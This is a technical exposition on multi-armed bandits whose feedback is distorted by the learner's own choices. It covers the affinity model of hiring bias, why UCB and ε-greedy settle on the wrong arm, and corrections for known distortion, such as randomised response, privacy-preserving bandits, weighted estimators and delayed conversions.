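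Faw and colleagues' guarantee for equal sampling contains the factor 1/f(1/(15K))², which is infinite for this function. A positive weight can also be too small to be useful in practice. In a remark, they describe a valid bias function that equals K^(−100) for shares up to slightly above 1/K. With ten arms and this bias function, equal sampling would need about 10^200 times as many observations as it would with unbiased feedback.

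The sign of f also matters. If f were −1, the best arm would have the lowest mean feedback, and a policy that drops the arms with the lowest averages would drop it. The paper's formal assumption allows negative values, but its proofs use f ≥ 0, and Faw and colleagues restrict f to values between 0 and 1 on their conference poster. Requiring f to be bounded adds nothing to the Lipschitz condition, since a function that is L-Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 1 cannot vary by more than L.

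### What monotonicity does

Equal shares give equal weights whether f rises or falls. With f(x) = 1 − x/2, for example, the panel becomes less generous to a group as the group grows, but the weights stay between 0.5 and 1, and equal sampling still ranks the arms correctly.

When the learner drops arms, the remaining arms get larger shares, so their weights cannot fall if f is non-decreasing. Faw and colleagues use this to put a lower limit on the weight of every remaining arm.

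Suppose instead that f(x) = max(0, 1/3 − x) and that the learner samples four arms equally. Each has a share of about 1/4 and a weight of about 1/12, so the learner can eventually identify the two worst arms and drop them. It then samples only the other two, and their shares rise. Once the number of times it has chosen each of them has doubled, their shares reach 1/3 and their weights reach zero. If the learner has not yet identified the better of the two, it never will by sampling only them. A learner that knew f could keep their shares below 1/3 by continuing to choose the dropped arms as well, but this would increase its regret.

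### What the Lipschitz condition does

A learner can choose only one arm at a time, so even equal sampling does not keep the shares exactly equal. If two arms each have a count of c, the learner chooses one when its share is 1/2 and then the other when its share is c/(2c + 1). These shares differ by 1/(4c + 2), so by the Lipschitz condition the weights differ by at most L/(4c + 2). Averaged over m turns, this error is of order L log(m)/m. The random error in an average of m observations is of order 1/√m, which is much larger when m is large. The difference in weights therefore becomes negligible before the learner has enough data to rank the arms.

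This argument fails for a function with a jump. Let f be 0.2 for shares below 1/2 and 1 for shares of 1/2 or more, and let arms 1 and 2 have true means of 0.4 and 0.8. If the counts start level and the learner always begins with arm 1, it chooses arm 1 at weight 1 and arm 2 at weight 0.2. The feedback means are then 0.4 and 0.16, so the worse arm always looks better, even though the shares become almost equal.

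Swapping the order of the arms every turn would fix this example, because each arm would then have an average weight of 0.6. But if arm 1 starts even one count ahead, then whenever the learner chooses an arm, that arm's share is at least 1/2 if it is arm 1 and below 1/2 if it is arm 2. A learner that knew the initial counts could first make them equal, then compare only observations made at a share of exactly 1/2. A learner that does not know them can still rely on equal sampling because of the Lipschitz condition.

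Jumps in the weights are plausible in practice. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (2016) studies groups whose members each vote for the candidate most similar to themselves, under admission rules that range from simple majority to consensus. If every panel member backed only their own group and a majority decided, a group's prospects would change abruptly when its share of the panel passed one half. The affinity model fits better when the panel averages its members' impressions.

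### Initial counts and the length of the horizon

Large initial counts can mislead the learner for a long time. Suppose f(x) = x and two arms have true means of 0.8 and 0.4 and initial counts of 100 and 10,000, respectively. Under equal sampling, the better arm has the higher mean feedback only after the learner has chosen each arm more than 9,800 times.

If the initial counts can be arbitrarily large, the impossibility result holds again, even when the learner knows f. Suppose f(x) = x and the initial counts are N and 2N, where N is far larger than the horizon. Whatever the learner does, the shares stay close to 1/3 and 2/3. With true means of 0.8 and 0.4, both feedback means are close to 0.27. Swapping both the true means and the initial counts between the arms gives a second problem with almost the same feedback but a different best arm. Therefore, no policy can guarantee sublinear regret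 over all initial counts at once.

For this reason, the guarantee Faw and colleagues prove applies only when the horizon is long enough for the initial counts. The largest initial count can be at most of order log(Kn), and the required horizon also grows with L and the difference between the largest and smallest counts. If the initial counts represent existing staff, a firm with 5,000 employees that plans 100 hires is far outside this range. Its panel's bias will hardly change over those hires, and equal sampling will not remove it.

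### A panel of fixed size

In the affinity model every past hire counts forever, so the panel grows without limit. Faw and colleagues name this as a limitation, since real panels have a bounded size, and suggest basing the weights on only the last M hires, but leave that version to future work. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* covers both growing groups and fixed-size groups, in which new members replace those who leave, but it focuses on how the group's composition evolves.

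A short calculation suggests that a panel of fixed size would make the learner's problem easier, but not if the learner samples the arms in rotation. Suppose the panel consists of the last five hires and there are ten groups. Each group's previous hire has left the panel before its next turn, so its share is always zero at that point and, with f(x) = x, the feedback reveals nothing.

The learner should instead hire from one group five times in a row. That group then fills the panel, and every further hire from it has weight f(1), the largest weight f allows. Every other group gets the same weight in its turn, so the comparison is fair even if f is unknown. With one long block per group, the extra regret is about M times the sum of the gaps, which does not grow with the horizon. This does not work in the original model, where old hires never leave the panel and each new block has to outweigh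 all the earlier ones.

### Groups with different means

The model has nothing to optimise unless some groups are better than others on average. Faw and colleagues consider this harmless when the groups are skill sets and the firm wants to know which skills suit the job, but problematic when the groups are defined by sensitive attributes such as those protected by discrimination law. For that case they suggest, as future work, a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees information about the available options before each choice.

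If all groups have the same mean, every gap is zero and every policy has zero regret, including one that only ever hires from a single group. Regret in this model therefore doesn't depend on fairness as such. The learner gives every group a chance by sampling them equally, but it does this to rank the groups and stops once it has.

Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, assume the opposite, that the groups are equal in reality and only the feedback makes them look different. Their algorithm learns a term for the societal bias and corrects for it. The feedback alone cannot show which assumption is right. Under theirs, a lasting difference between the groups' average feedback is evidence of bias, whereas in the affinity model a difference that persists at equal shares is evidence of merit.

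### Earlier and later work

*On Mitigating Unconscious Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, an earlier version of the paper by Faw, Caramanis and colleagues, had a broader motivation that included media stereotypes. It used computer programming, which people in the United States regarded as a woman's job in the 1940s, to show that a bias can reverse as a workforce changes. Its algorithm required the exact bias model, and its regret was at most K² times the regret in the standard problem. The 2025 paper, published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, removed the need to know the bias model. ML Anthology's *Faw, Matthew* page lists no later paper on the model.

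*Influential Bandits* (2025) studies a related problem in which choosing one arm also affects all the others, but the choices change the actual losses, not just the signal. On some instances, every algorithm has at least linear regret. A standard confidence-bound algorithm can have regret that grows almost as fast as the square of the horizon, so its average loss per round keeps growing. The affinity model allows much lower regret because the learner's choices never change the true means.

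## Why standard algorithms settle on the wrong arm

In the affinity model, a learner can rank the arms correctly by keeping their shares equal. Standard algorithms instead choose an arm more often when its feedback is better. Each extra choice raises that arm's weight, which improves its feedback further. An arm that leads early can therefore stay ahead even if it is the worse one.

### The share at which the ranking flips

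Take two arms with f(x) = x, and let x be the share of arm 1. The feedback means are μ_1 x and μ_2(1 − x), so arm 1 looks better only if

x > μ_2/(μ_1 + μ_2).

For true means of 0.9 and 0.8, this threshold is about 0.47, so arm 1 looks better only if its count is more than 8/9 of arm 2's. For true means of 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.1, so even an arm nine times as good looks worse once its share falls below a tenth.

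Suppose a learner sees both feedback means exactly and always chooses the arm with the higher one. The table shows what happens from two starting points, with true means of 0.9 and 0.8. Each cell gives the feedback means of arms 1 and 2.

| Initial counts | At the start | After 100 rounds | After 900 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 and 55 | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.20, 0.62 | 0.04, 0.76 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.68, 0.20 | 0.86, 0.04 |

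From the first starting point, the learner chooses arm 2 every time and loses 0.1 per round, while the feedback from that arm rises from 0.44 to 0.76. The threshold is an unstable equilibrium because following the feedback on either side of it moves the share further away.

Recovery also becomes harder with time. In the first row, after 900 rounds, the learner would have to choose arm 1 about 800 consecutive times before arm 1 looked better.

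For a general bias function, arm 1 looks better when μ_1 f(x) > μ_2 f(1 − x). With the sigmoid function, whose values lie between 0.5 and 0.73, the threshold for true means of 0.9 and 0.8 falls to about 0.34. If μ_2/μ_1 is below f(0)/f(1), about 0.68, there is no threshold and arm 1 looks better at every share. True means of 0.9 and 0.6 satisfy this condition. With f(x) = x, by contrast, any arm with a positive true mean looks best once its share is large enough, however many arms there are.

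### Why exploration does not correct the ranking

UCB never abandons an arm, because the margin it adds to a neglected arm's average keeps growing. In a standard bandit problem, this is enough to correct an early mistake. Here, the neglected arm's weight is very small by the time the learner returns to it.

Suppose UCB has settled on arm 2, with average feedback close to 0.8, and arm 1's average is close to zero. If the margin is √(2 log(t)/T_i), UCB returns to arm 1 only when arm 1's margin reaches about 0.8. It has therefore chosen arm 1 about 2 log(t)/0.8² times by round t, or about 43 times in the first million rounds. If the initial counts are small, arm 1's share is about 0.00004. UCB's few observations of arm 1 support the wrong ranking.

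Exploring at random does not solve the problem either. The ε-greedy algorithm chooses an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses the arm with the highest average. If it has settled on arm 2, arm 1's share of rounds approaches ε/2. For true means of 0.9 and 0.8, this share exceeds the threshold only if ε is more than about 0.94. A learner that chooses at random in 94% of rounds has linear regret.

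Discarding old observations helps when the rewards change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) studies bandits in which the reward distributions change at most once, for reasons unrelated to the learner's choices. An algorithm that has collected many observations before the change can take a long time to reverse its ranking of the arms. For every value of ε, the paper constructs a problem in which ε-greedy has regret of at least n/8, and it shows that UCB can also have linear regret. In this setting the new observations are accurate, but the old ones outweigh them. Discarding old observations would not help a learner that has settled on the wrong arm in the affinity model, because its newest observations are the most distorted.

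### A linear lower bound for UCB

Faw and colleagues prove that UCB has linear regret on a specific problem with two arms, yes-or-no feedback and f(x) = x. The true means are 0.9 and 0.8, and the initial counts are 10 for the better arm and 16216^1.5, or about 2.06 million, for the worse one. UCB tries each arm once and then uses the margin √(2 log(t)/T_i). Its regret satisfies

R(n) ≥ 0.098n for every n ≥ 16,207.

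Always choosing the worse arm would give 0.1n, so UCB does almost as badly as possible.

For comparison, *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011) reports simulations with the same true means and unbiased feedback. Over 20,000 rounds, most of the algorithms tested there chose the worse arm only about 300 times on average, for a regret of about 30. The lower bound with biased feedback is 1,960. (The UCB version in those simulations used a margin half as wide, so it explored less than the one in the theorem.)

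### How the proof works

UCB's choices change the feedback, and the feedback changes its later choices. To separate the two, Faw and colleagues compare the biased problem with a frozen one, a standard bandit problem whose means never change. They set the frozen means as if arm 1's initial count were 16,216 instead of 10. Arm 1's share would then be

s = 16216/(16216 + 16216^1.5) ≈ 0.0078,

which gives frozen means of about 0.007 and 0.794. In the frozen problem, arm 2 really is the better arm.

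As long as arm 1's share in the biased problem is at most s, its feedback mean there is no higher than in the frozen problem, and arm 2's is no lower. One would therefore expect UCB to choose arm 1 no more often in the biased problem than in the frozen one. The proof establishes this with a coupling, which runs one copy of UCB on each problem and links their random outcomes:

- If both copies choose arm 1, the biased copy can see a 1 only if the frozen copy also sees a 1.
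- If both choose arm 2, the frozen copy can see a 1 only if the biased copy does.
- If the biased copy chooses arm 2 and the frozen copy chooses arm 1, the procedure stores both outcomes. It uses them when the opposite happens, so that it can still pair outcomes from the same arm.

Each copy, taken alone, still sees outcomes with the correct probabilities.

Suppose the biased copy were about to overtake the frozen copy in its number of choices of arm 1. The two copies would then have chosen arm 1 the same number of times, and likewise arm 2, so their margins would be the same. Because of the pairing, the biased copy's average would be no higher for arm 1 and no lower for arm 2. Since both copies break ties in the same way, the biased copy would choose arm 2 whenever the frozen copy did, so it cannot overtake.

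This comparison requires arm 1's share to stay at or below s. It does up to round 16,207, whatever UCB chooses, because choosing arm 1 every time would only bring its count to 16,216 by then. The proof then continues one round at a time. If the frozen copy has chosen arm 1 in at most a fraction s of the first t rounds, so has the biased copy. Arm 1's share in the biased problem is a weighted average of the biased copy's fraction and arm 1's tiny initial share, so it is also at most s, and the comparison holds for the next round.

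The last step shows that the frozen copy is very likely to stay within this limit. Since the frozen problem is a standard bandit, Faw and colleagues can use an existing concentration bound by Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári. Write D for the frozen gap, which is about 0.787, and let

c(t) = 1 + 8 log(t)/D².

For any x ≥ c(t), the probability that UCB chooses the worse arm more than x times in t rounds is at most

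t^(1 − 4x/c(t)) + 1/(3x³).

With x = st, both terms shrink at least as fast as 1/t³, and their sum over all rounds from t = 16,207 is about 0.0013. (By that round, UCB would typically have chosen arm 1 about 30 times, well below the limit st of about 126.) With probability above 0.99, UCB therefore chooses arm 2 in at least 99% of the rounds of the biased problem. Multiplying the gap of 0.1 by 0.99 for the probability and 0.99 for the share of rounds gives 0.098.

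The paper's lemma misprints 16216 as 16126. The concentration bound requires st ≥ c(t) at the first round where the proof uses it. This condition narrowly holds with 16216 (126.280 ≥ 126.279) but fails with 16126 (about 125.9 < 126.2).

### Smaller initial counts

With an initial count of two million, arm 1 cannot have the higher feedback mean until the learner has chosen it about 1.8 million times. Up to that horizon, arm 2 looks better in every round whatever the learner does, so the theorem shows only the effect of the misleading start. Self-reinforcement matters at longer horizons, where another policy could have reversed the ranking but UCB does not.

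The same proof works with much smaller counts, though the bound is slightly weaker. If the initial counts are 10 and 7,500, and the frozen means are set as if arm 1's count were 1,400, the proof's conditions still hold and UCB's regret is at least 0.084n for every n ≥ 1,391. Here, choosing arm 1 about 6,700 times in a row would be enough to make it look better, so at a horizon of a million rounds UCB fails because of its own choices.

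Even a start that favours the better arm does not prevent linear regret. Faw and colleagues remark that when the feedback is yes-or-no, UCB can have an unlucky start from any fixed initial counts. For example, every early observation of arm 1 may be a 0 and every early observation of arm 2 a 1. If this lasts long enough, the counts become as unequal as in the theorem, and the same argument then applies. The required length does not depend on the horizon n, so neither does the probability p of such a start, and the expected regret is at least of order pn.

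The remark gives no value for p, and its example yields an extremely small one. The probability of 7,500 successes in a row from arm 2 is less than 0.8^7500, or about 10^(−727). UCB can also settle on arm 2 after less extreme starts, so the true probability is higher, but the argument doesn't show by how much.

Unlucky starts happen in standard bandit problems too. As *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* explains, the learner may underestimate the best arm early on and then play it so rarely that it has little chance to discover the mistake. The regret in such a run is of order n. According to the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the probability of this under UCB falls polynomially as the horizon n grows. For a version of UCB that knows the horizon, *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010)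 states that regret exceeds a fixed multiple of log(n) with probability at most of order 1/n. Since these runs lose an amount of order n, they then add only a bounded amount to the expected regret. In the affinity model, the probability of such a run does not shrink as n grows, so these runs add an amount proportional to n.

### When popularity depends on past rewards

*Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018) finds a similar failure in a model of online platforms. Each arm is a type of content, and an arriving user gives a reward only for content they prefer. The more rewards an arm has already produced, the more likely the next user is to prefer it. The learner sees the rewards it is meant to maximise, but its choices change which users arrive.

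If UCB offers the best arm to a user who does not prefer it, the arm's average reward falls and its popularity does not grow. Shah and colleagues prove that, with positive probability, UCB never receives a reward from the best arm. UCB's regret is therefore linear.

Choosing arms at random for a while and then committing to the one with the most rewards does not reliably solve this problem, because regret is still linear when popularity is proportional to past rewards raised to a power greater than 1. The paper's own algorithm explores by choosing the arm with the lowest total reward so far, which keeps the arms' popularity balanced until it has enough evidence. When popularity is directly proportional to past rewards, this algorithm's regret is of order log²(n), up to further logarithmic factors. In the affinity model, by contrast, the weights depend on how many times each arm has been chosen,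 so the learner can balance them without considering the outcomes.

### Simulations

Faw and colleagues simulated UCB, EXP3 and EXP3-IX on two arms with yes-or-no feedback, true means of 0.4 and 0.6, and f(x) = x. The better arm always started with a count of 10, while the worse arm started with one of 13 counts from 1 to 200. For each of these starting counts, they recorded the fraction of runs in which an algorithm chose the worse arm in more than half of the 20,000 rounds. Each such run has a regret of more than 2,000.

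EXP3-IX is a variant of EXP3 that divides each observation by the probability of choosing that arm plus a small constant, so that rarely chosen arms produce less extreme estimates. *Explore no more* (2015) proves a regret bound for it that holds with high probability, not just on average. But the bound measures regret in the feedback, comparing the learner with what each arm would have returned in the same rounds, at the weights that the learner's own choices produced. If the learner has settled on the worse arm, the better arm has a small weight in those rounds and would have returned little. The learner can therefore have low regret by this measure but linear regret in true reward.

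When the worse arm had a large initial share, all three algorithms were more likely than not to choose it in most rounds. Even when the better arm had a large initial share, some runs ended with the worse arm ahead. The threshold formula helps explain the first result. The worse arm looks better when its share exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to an initial count of 15. Eight of the 13 initial counts are above 15.

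Unlike in the theorem, the horizon was long enough to overcome the initial counts. Even with initial counts of 200 and 10, the feedback means would have been in the right order once each arm had been chosen about 370 times. The algorithms failed because they did not sample the arms evenly for long enough.

These experiments are small. The paper gives 60 repeats per setting in one place and 50 in another. With 50, an estimated failure rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* used 50,000 runs for its two-arm problem and found that 1,000 or fewer were unreliable, because rare failures have a large effect on average regret. Failures are common with biased feedback, so 50 runs are enough to reveal them but too few to estimate their frequency precisely. The experiments also use a single horizon, so they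 cannot show how regret grows. The evidence for linear growth comes from the theorem, which covers only UCB.

A second set of simulations used Gaussian feedback and varied the difference between the initial counts. Faw and colleagues tested LUCB, which compares the leading arm with its strongest challenger in each round, and the algorithm from *Efficient-UCBV* (2017), which eliminates arms using estimates of their variance. Both often chose the worse arm in most rounds of a run. An elimination algorithm that samples all remaining arms equally succeeded in the same environment, which suggests that eliminating arms is not enough if the learner samples the remaining ones unequally. But each setting had only ten runs, and an algorithm that never failed in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

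## Known distortion and the cost of correcting it

When the mapping from each arm's reward to its feedback is known, a learner can reverse the distortion and does not have to settle on the wrong arm. The correction removes the bias but makes each observation noisier, so the learner needs more observations.

### Randomised response

*Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) takes its main example from survey research. In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed a method for questions that people are reluctant to answer truthfully. In its simplest form, each respondent uses a private random device and gives the opposite of the true answer with probability q. The interviewer knows q but not which answers are false.

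If the rewards of a bandit are yes-or-no and a device flips each one with probability q, an arm with true mean μ has a feedback mean of

q + (1 − 2q)μ.

When q is below ½, the arms stay in the right order but every gap is multiplied by 1 − 2q, so the number of observations needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q)². This factor is about 1.6 for q = 0.1 and 25 for q = 0.4. At q = ½ every gap is zero, so the feedback can't be used to tell the arms apart.

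The factor of 25 assumes that flipping leaves the noise unchanged, which is roughly true for means near ½. Rewards with means near 0 or 1 vary less, so flipping also adds noise. For true means of 0.9 and 0.8 and q = 0.4, the feedback means are 0.58 and 0.56. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two arms falls from 0.044 to 0.0008, so the learner needs about 54 times as many observations.

### Corrupt bandits

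When q is the same for every arm, a standard algorithm finds the best arm without knowing q. Knowing the distortion matters when it differs between arms. In the corrupt bandit model of Gajane and colleagues, the feedback mean of arm i is λ_i = g_i(μ_i), where the learner knows each function g_i. The functions are continuous and can differ completely between arms.

For yes-or-no feedback, they prove that any consistent policy has regret of at least

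log(n) × Σ Δ_i/d(λ_i, g_i(μ*))

for large n, where the sum runs over the inferior arms and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for yes-or-no outcomes. The proof follows the Lai–Robbins argument. It raises the true mean of arm i to slightly above μ*, which moves that arm's feedback mean from λ_i to about g_i(μ*). The learner has to choose arm i often enough to rule out this change. The best arm's own feedback mean does not appear in the formula, so two arms can have identical feedback means and still be easy to tell apart.

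The hiring panel that overlooks some good hires is a special case in which g_i(μ) is μ times a constant weight. In the earlier example, the two groups have true means of 0.8 and 0.4 and weights of 0.5 and 1, so both have a feedback mean of 0.4. If the second group were as good as the first, its feedback mean would be 0.8. For 1,000 hires, the formula gives a regret of about 7, whereas the worst-case regret is at least 200 when the learner does not know which weight belongs to which group.

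If g_i rises and then falls, λ_i and g_i(μ*) can coincide, and no amount of feedback from arm i then shows that it is inferior. Gajane and colleagues therefore require each function to be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in their algorithms:

- **kl-UCB-CF** finds, for each arm, the largest true mean x that is still compatible with the feedback, and chooses the arm for which x is highest. With an average feedback of λ̂_i, a value x is compatible if T_i × d(λ̂_i, g_i(x)) is at most log(t) + 3 log(log(t)).
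- **UCB-CF** is simpler. It adds a margin to the average feedback and applies the inverse of g_i to the result. If g_i is decreasing, low feedback indicates a high reward, so the algorithm subtracts the margin instead.
- **TS-CF** is a version of Thompson sampling, the method that grew out of Thompson's 1933 paper. It draws a plausible feedback mean for each arm from a posterior distribution, converts it into a true mean and chooses the arm with the highest result.

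The regret of kl-UCB-CF and TS-CF matches the lower bound in the limit. UCB-CF also has logarithmic regret, but with a larger constant.

In one simulation with ten arms, the best arm has a true mean of 0.9 and the other nine have 0.8. The flip probability is 0.4 for the best arm and 0.1 for the others, so their feedback means are 0.58 and 0.74 respectively. An algorithm that treats feedback as reward loses close to 0.1 per round, or 10,000 over the 100,000 rounds. The lower bound on regret is about 530. The heavy flipping on the best arm does not affect this bound, because the learner chooses that arm in most rounds and collects plenty of data on it. If the inferior arms had the flip probability of 0.4 instead, the logarithmic formula for the bound would give about 12,700. This is more than any policy can lose in 100,000 rounds, so at that level of distortion the formula is informative only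 at longer horizons.

The same simulation includes a naive method that inverts each observation separately and passes the results to a standard algorithm. For q = 0.4, this replaces every 0 with −2 and every 1 with 3. These values have the right average, but the method ignores their larger variance, and it did worse than the new algorithms. With a curved function, the learner has to average the feedback before inverting it, because inverting each observation gives the wrong average. For example, if g(μ) = μ² and the true mean is 0.5, the feedback is 1 a quarter of the time. Taking the square root of each 0 and 1 changes nothing, so the average stays at 0.25.

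*Local Differential Privacy for Sequential Decision Making in a Changing Environment* (2023) extends the approach to true means that change over time. Its algorithm uses only recent feedback, and its regret is of order √n up to logarithmic factors, as it is without corruption.

### The price of privacy

Randomised response is also a privacy mechanism. A mechanism is ε-locally private if no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one reward as under any other. A smaller ε means more privacy. Flipping yes-or-no rewards with probability q = 1/(1 + e^ε) meets this condition exactly, so q = 0.4 gives ε ≈ 0.41.

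A cleverer mechanism cannot avoid most of the cost. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy*, prove that under every ε-locally private mechanism, regret is at least

log(n)/(e^ε − e^(−ε))² × Σ 1/Δ_i

for large n. For small ε this grows as 1/ε². Ordinary UCB on flipped rewards has a regret bound that is 1/(1 − 2q)² times the usual one, and this factor also grows as 1/ε². The two bounds therefore agree on how regret depends on ε, though their constants are far apart.

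Ren and colleagues also consider adding random noise to each reward, which does not change the gaps but makes the feedback more variable. Their bound for this method is (1 + 4/ε)² times the usual one, or about 118 times at ε = 0.41, compared with 25 times for flipping. Part of the difference may come from a loose inequality in the proof, but flipping also tended to do better in their simulations.

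The extra regret arises because the learner never sees the true reward. Under global privacy, the learner does see it and only has to prevent others from inferring individual rewards from its choices. *Optimal Regret of Bernoulli Bandits under Global Differential Privacy* (2025) shows that when the privacy requirement is weak enough, the lower bound on regret is the same as without privacy.

### Weights that change over time

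The weight W may also differ from one pull to the next, as in the affinity model. If the learner always knows W, and the feedback is Y = Wμ plus noise with variance 1, then Y/W has mean μ and variance 1/W². An observation at weight 0.1 therefore has a variance of 100 after correction. Faw and colleagues call this the problem of exploding variance.

They give this factor for single observations. How best to combine observations with different weights is a separate calculation, which does not come from their paper. The obvious choice is the plain average of the corrected observations. Over m pulls its variance is

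(1/m²) Σ 1/W²,

so a few pulls with tiny weights can ruin it. A better choice, which also served the policy of long blocks in the affinity model, gives more influence to the pulls with larger weights:

μ̂ = ΣWY/ΣW², with variance 1/ΣW².

No other unbiased weighted sum of the observations has a lower variance. A sum ΣcY is unbiased if ΣcW = 1, and its variance is Σc². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 1 = (ΣcW)² ≤ Σc² × ΣW², so the variance is at least 1/ΣW².

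Suppose the learner has chosen an arm 90 times at weight 0.1 and 10 times at weight 1. The plain average has a variance of 9,010/10,000, or about 0.90. The better estimator has a variance of 1/10.9, or about 0.09. Using only the 10 pulls at weight 1 would give a variance of 0.10, so including the other 90 in a plain average makes the variance about nine times larger.

ΣW² is called the effective sample size because an average of that many undistorted observations would have the same variance. In the example, 100 pulls have an effective sample size of 10.9. The same sum appears in Faw and colleagues' proof of their regret lower bound, which holds even for a learner that knows the weights.

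Survey statisticians use the same name for a different quantity, (Σw)²/Σw², which measures how unequal the weights are. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) uses it to describe how many units a weighted regression effectively draws on. For 100 pulls that all have weight 0.1, the survey quantity equals 100, while ΣW² equals 1.

The variance formula above treats the weights as fixed in advance, but in a bandit they depend on earlier choices, which depend on earlier feedback. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, provide a confidence bound that allows for this. They study bandits in which some actions have noisier feedback than others, and they use weighted least squares, a method from 1936 that gives noisy observations less influence. Applied to one arm with known weights, it yields the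 estimator above with a small constant v added to the denominator. Writing S for ΣW², their bound becomes

|μ̂ − μ| ≤ (√(2 log(√(1 + S/v)/δ)) + |μ|√v)/√(S + v).

The confidence interval holds in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Its width shrinks roughly as 1/√S, regardless of the number of pulls.

### The best estimator depends on the noise

The factor 1/W² applies when the noise has a fixed size. When the panel scales the whole reward, correction adds no noise. Yes-or-no feedback lies between these cases. If the feedback is 1 with probability Wμ, the corrected observation has variance μ/W − μ². For a true mean of 0.4 and a weight of 0.1, this is 3.84, which is 16 times the variance without distortion, whereas the factor 1/W² would give 100 times.

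The table gives the variance of four estimators for the same 90 pulls at weight 0.1 and 10 pulls at weight 1.

| Estimator | Noise with variance 1 | Yes-or-no feedback, true mean 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of Y/W | 0.90 | 0.035 |
| ΣY/ΣW | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| ΣWY/ΣW² | 0.09 | 0.020 |
| Average of the 10 pulls at weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.024 |

For yes-or-no feedback, the simple ratio ΣY/ΣW is the best of the four. Lagrée, Vernade and Cappé (2016) use it for items on a web page in *Multiple-Play Bandits in the Position-Based Model*. A user clicks on an item only after looking at its position, so the click rate is the item's appeal multiplied by the probability that the user looks there. The website can estimate these probabilities from past data, since page layouts change less often than content. Lagrée and colleagues show that the variance of ΣY/ΣW is at most 1/(1 − μ) times the theoretical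 minimum, and warn that the plain average becomes very unreliable if users are unlikely to look at even one of the positions.

In *Position-Based Multiple-Play Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, Gauthier, Gaudel and Fromont (2020) drop the requirement that the learner know the viewing probabilities, which they describe as very difficult to obtain in practice.

### When the learner collects its observations

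Even the best estimator is inaccurate if the learner chooses an arm at the wrong times. In the affinity model with f(x) = x, suppose two arms have initial counts of 1 and the learner chooses arm 1 only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After a million rounds it has chosen arm 1 a thousand times. At the k-th of these choices, the arm's weight is k/(k² + 1), so the squared weights add up to only 0.77, and the thousand observations together give less information about the arm than one undistorted observation would.

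If the learner had instead alternated between the arms for the first 2,000 rounds, each weight would have been about ½, and a thousand pulls would have given an effective sample size of about 250. When exploration is spread out over time, the learner must choose the neglected arm about t^(2/3) times for its effective sample size to grow as log(t). UCB returns to a neglected arm much less often than that, so those pulls yield almost no information even when the learner corrects the feedback perfectly.

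Kirschner and Krause identify a related weakness of UCB in their setting, where if every action comes in a low-noise and a high-noise version with the same reward, UCB is as likely to choose one as the other. Their alternative, information-directed sampling, chooses actions with a small ratio of squared expected regret to information gained. Their regret guarantees do not carry over to the affinity model, because an arm's noise after correction there depends on all earlier choices, not just on the arm.

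Getting better observations can also increase regret. An item near the top of a web page gets more attention, so the learner can estimate its quality faster. But if the item is poor, it has taken the place of a better one where most users look.

### A simulation with corrected feedback

Faw and colleagues tested correction with UCB-V, a version of UCB whose margin depends on the estimated variance of an arm's rewards and on an upper limit on their size. The two arms had true means of 0.4 and 0.6, yes-or-no feedback and f(x) = x. The worse arm started with a count of 100 and the better one with 10. They ran the algorithm 40 times over 200,000 rounds, both with the true rewards and with feedback divided by its weight.

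With corrected feedback, UCB-V chose the worse arm far more often, and the results varied more between runs. Faw and colleagues plotted the number of these choices divided by √t. They say the graph does not settle whether regret grows as √t, but that logarithmic growth is unlikely. They do not prove a lower bound for UCB-V with corrected feedback, and the simulation does not show that regret is linear.

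Corrected feedback has no fixed upper limit. At the start, the better arm has a weight of 1/11, so its corrected feedback is 11 about 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. If its weight falls to 1/1,000, a single success counts as 1,000. Faw and colleagues therefore changed UCB-V to estimate the limit from the largest value seen so far for each arm. This estimate can be much too low, since an arm that has returned only zeros may next return a large value. The poor results may be due partly to this change and partly to UCB-V's use of plain averages. The experiment did not test an algorithm built on ΣY/ΣW or ΣWY/ΣW².

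### Delayed conversions

In online advertising, the weight can be the probability that the learner has seen the outcome yet. A click comes within seconds, but the sale the advertiser wants (a conversion) may take days. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite Olivier Chapelle's analysis of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which only 35% of conversions came within an hour of the advert and about 13% came more than two weeks after it.

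Each display of advert i leads to a conversion with probability μ_i, after a random delay whose distribution the learner knows. Let τ_d be the probability that the delay is at most d rounds. If the learner chose advert i in round s, by round t it has seen a conversion from that display with probability τ_(t−s) × μ_i. If it has not seen one, it cannot tell whether the customer will buy later or not at all.

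This ambiguity rules out a common method for delayed feedback, which counts an observation only when it arrives. Only conversions ever arrive, so every advert would have an average of 1. Vernade and colleagues instead divide the number of conversions seen so far by Ñ, the sum of the weights τ_(t−s) over the advert's displays. Their algorithm, DelayedUCB, adds a margin of √(βN/2)/Ñ to this estimate, where N is the number of displays and β is slightly more than log(t).

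If every conversion is eventually observed, however late, and the average delay is finite, the lower bound is the same as without delays. The weight of every past display rises towards 1, so the delays add only lower-order terms to the regret. In the affinity model, by contrast, the weight of an observation never rises after the learner makes it.

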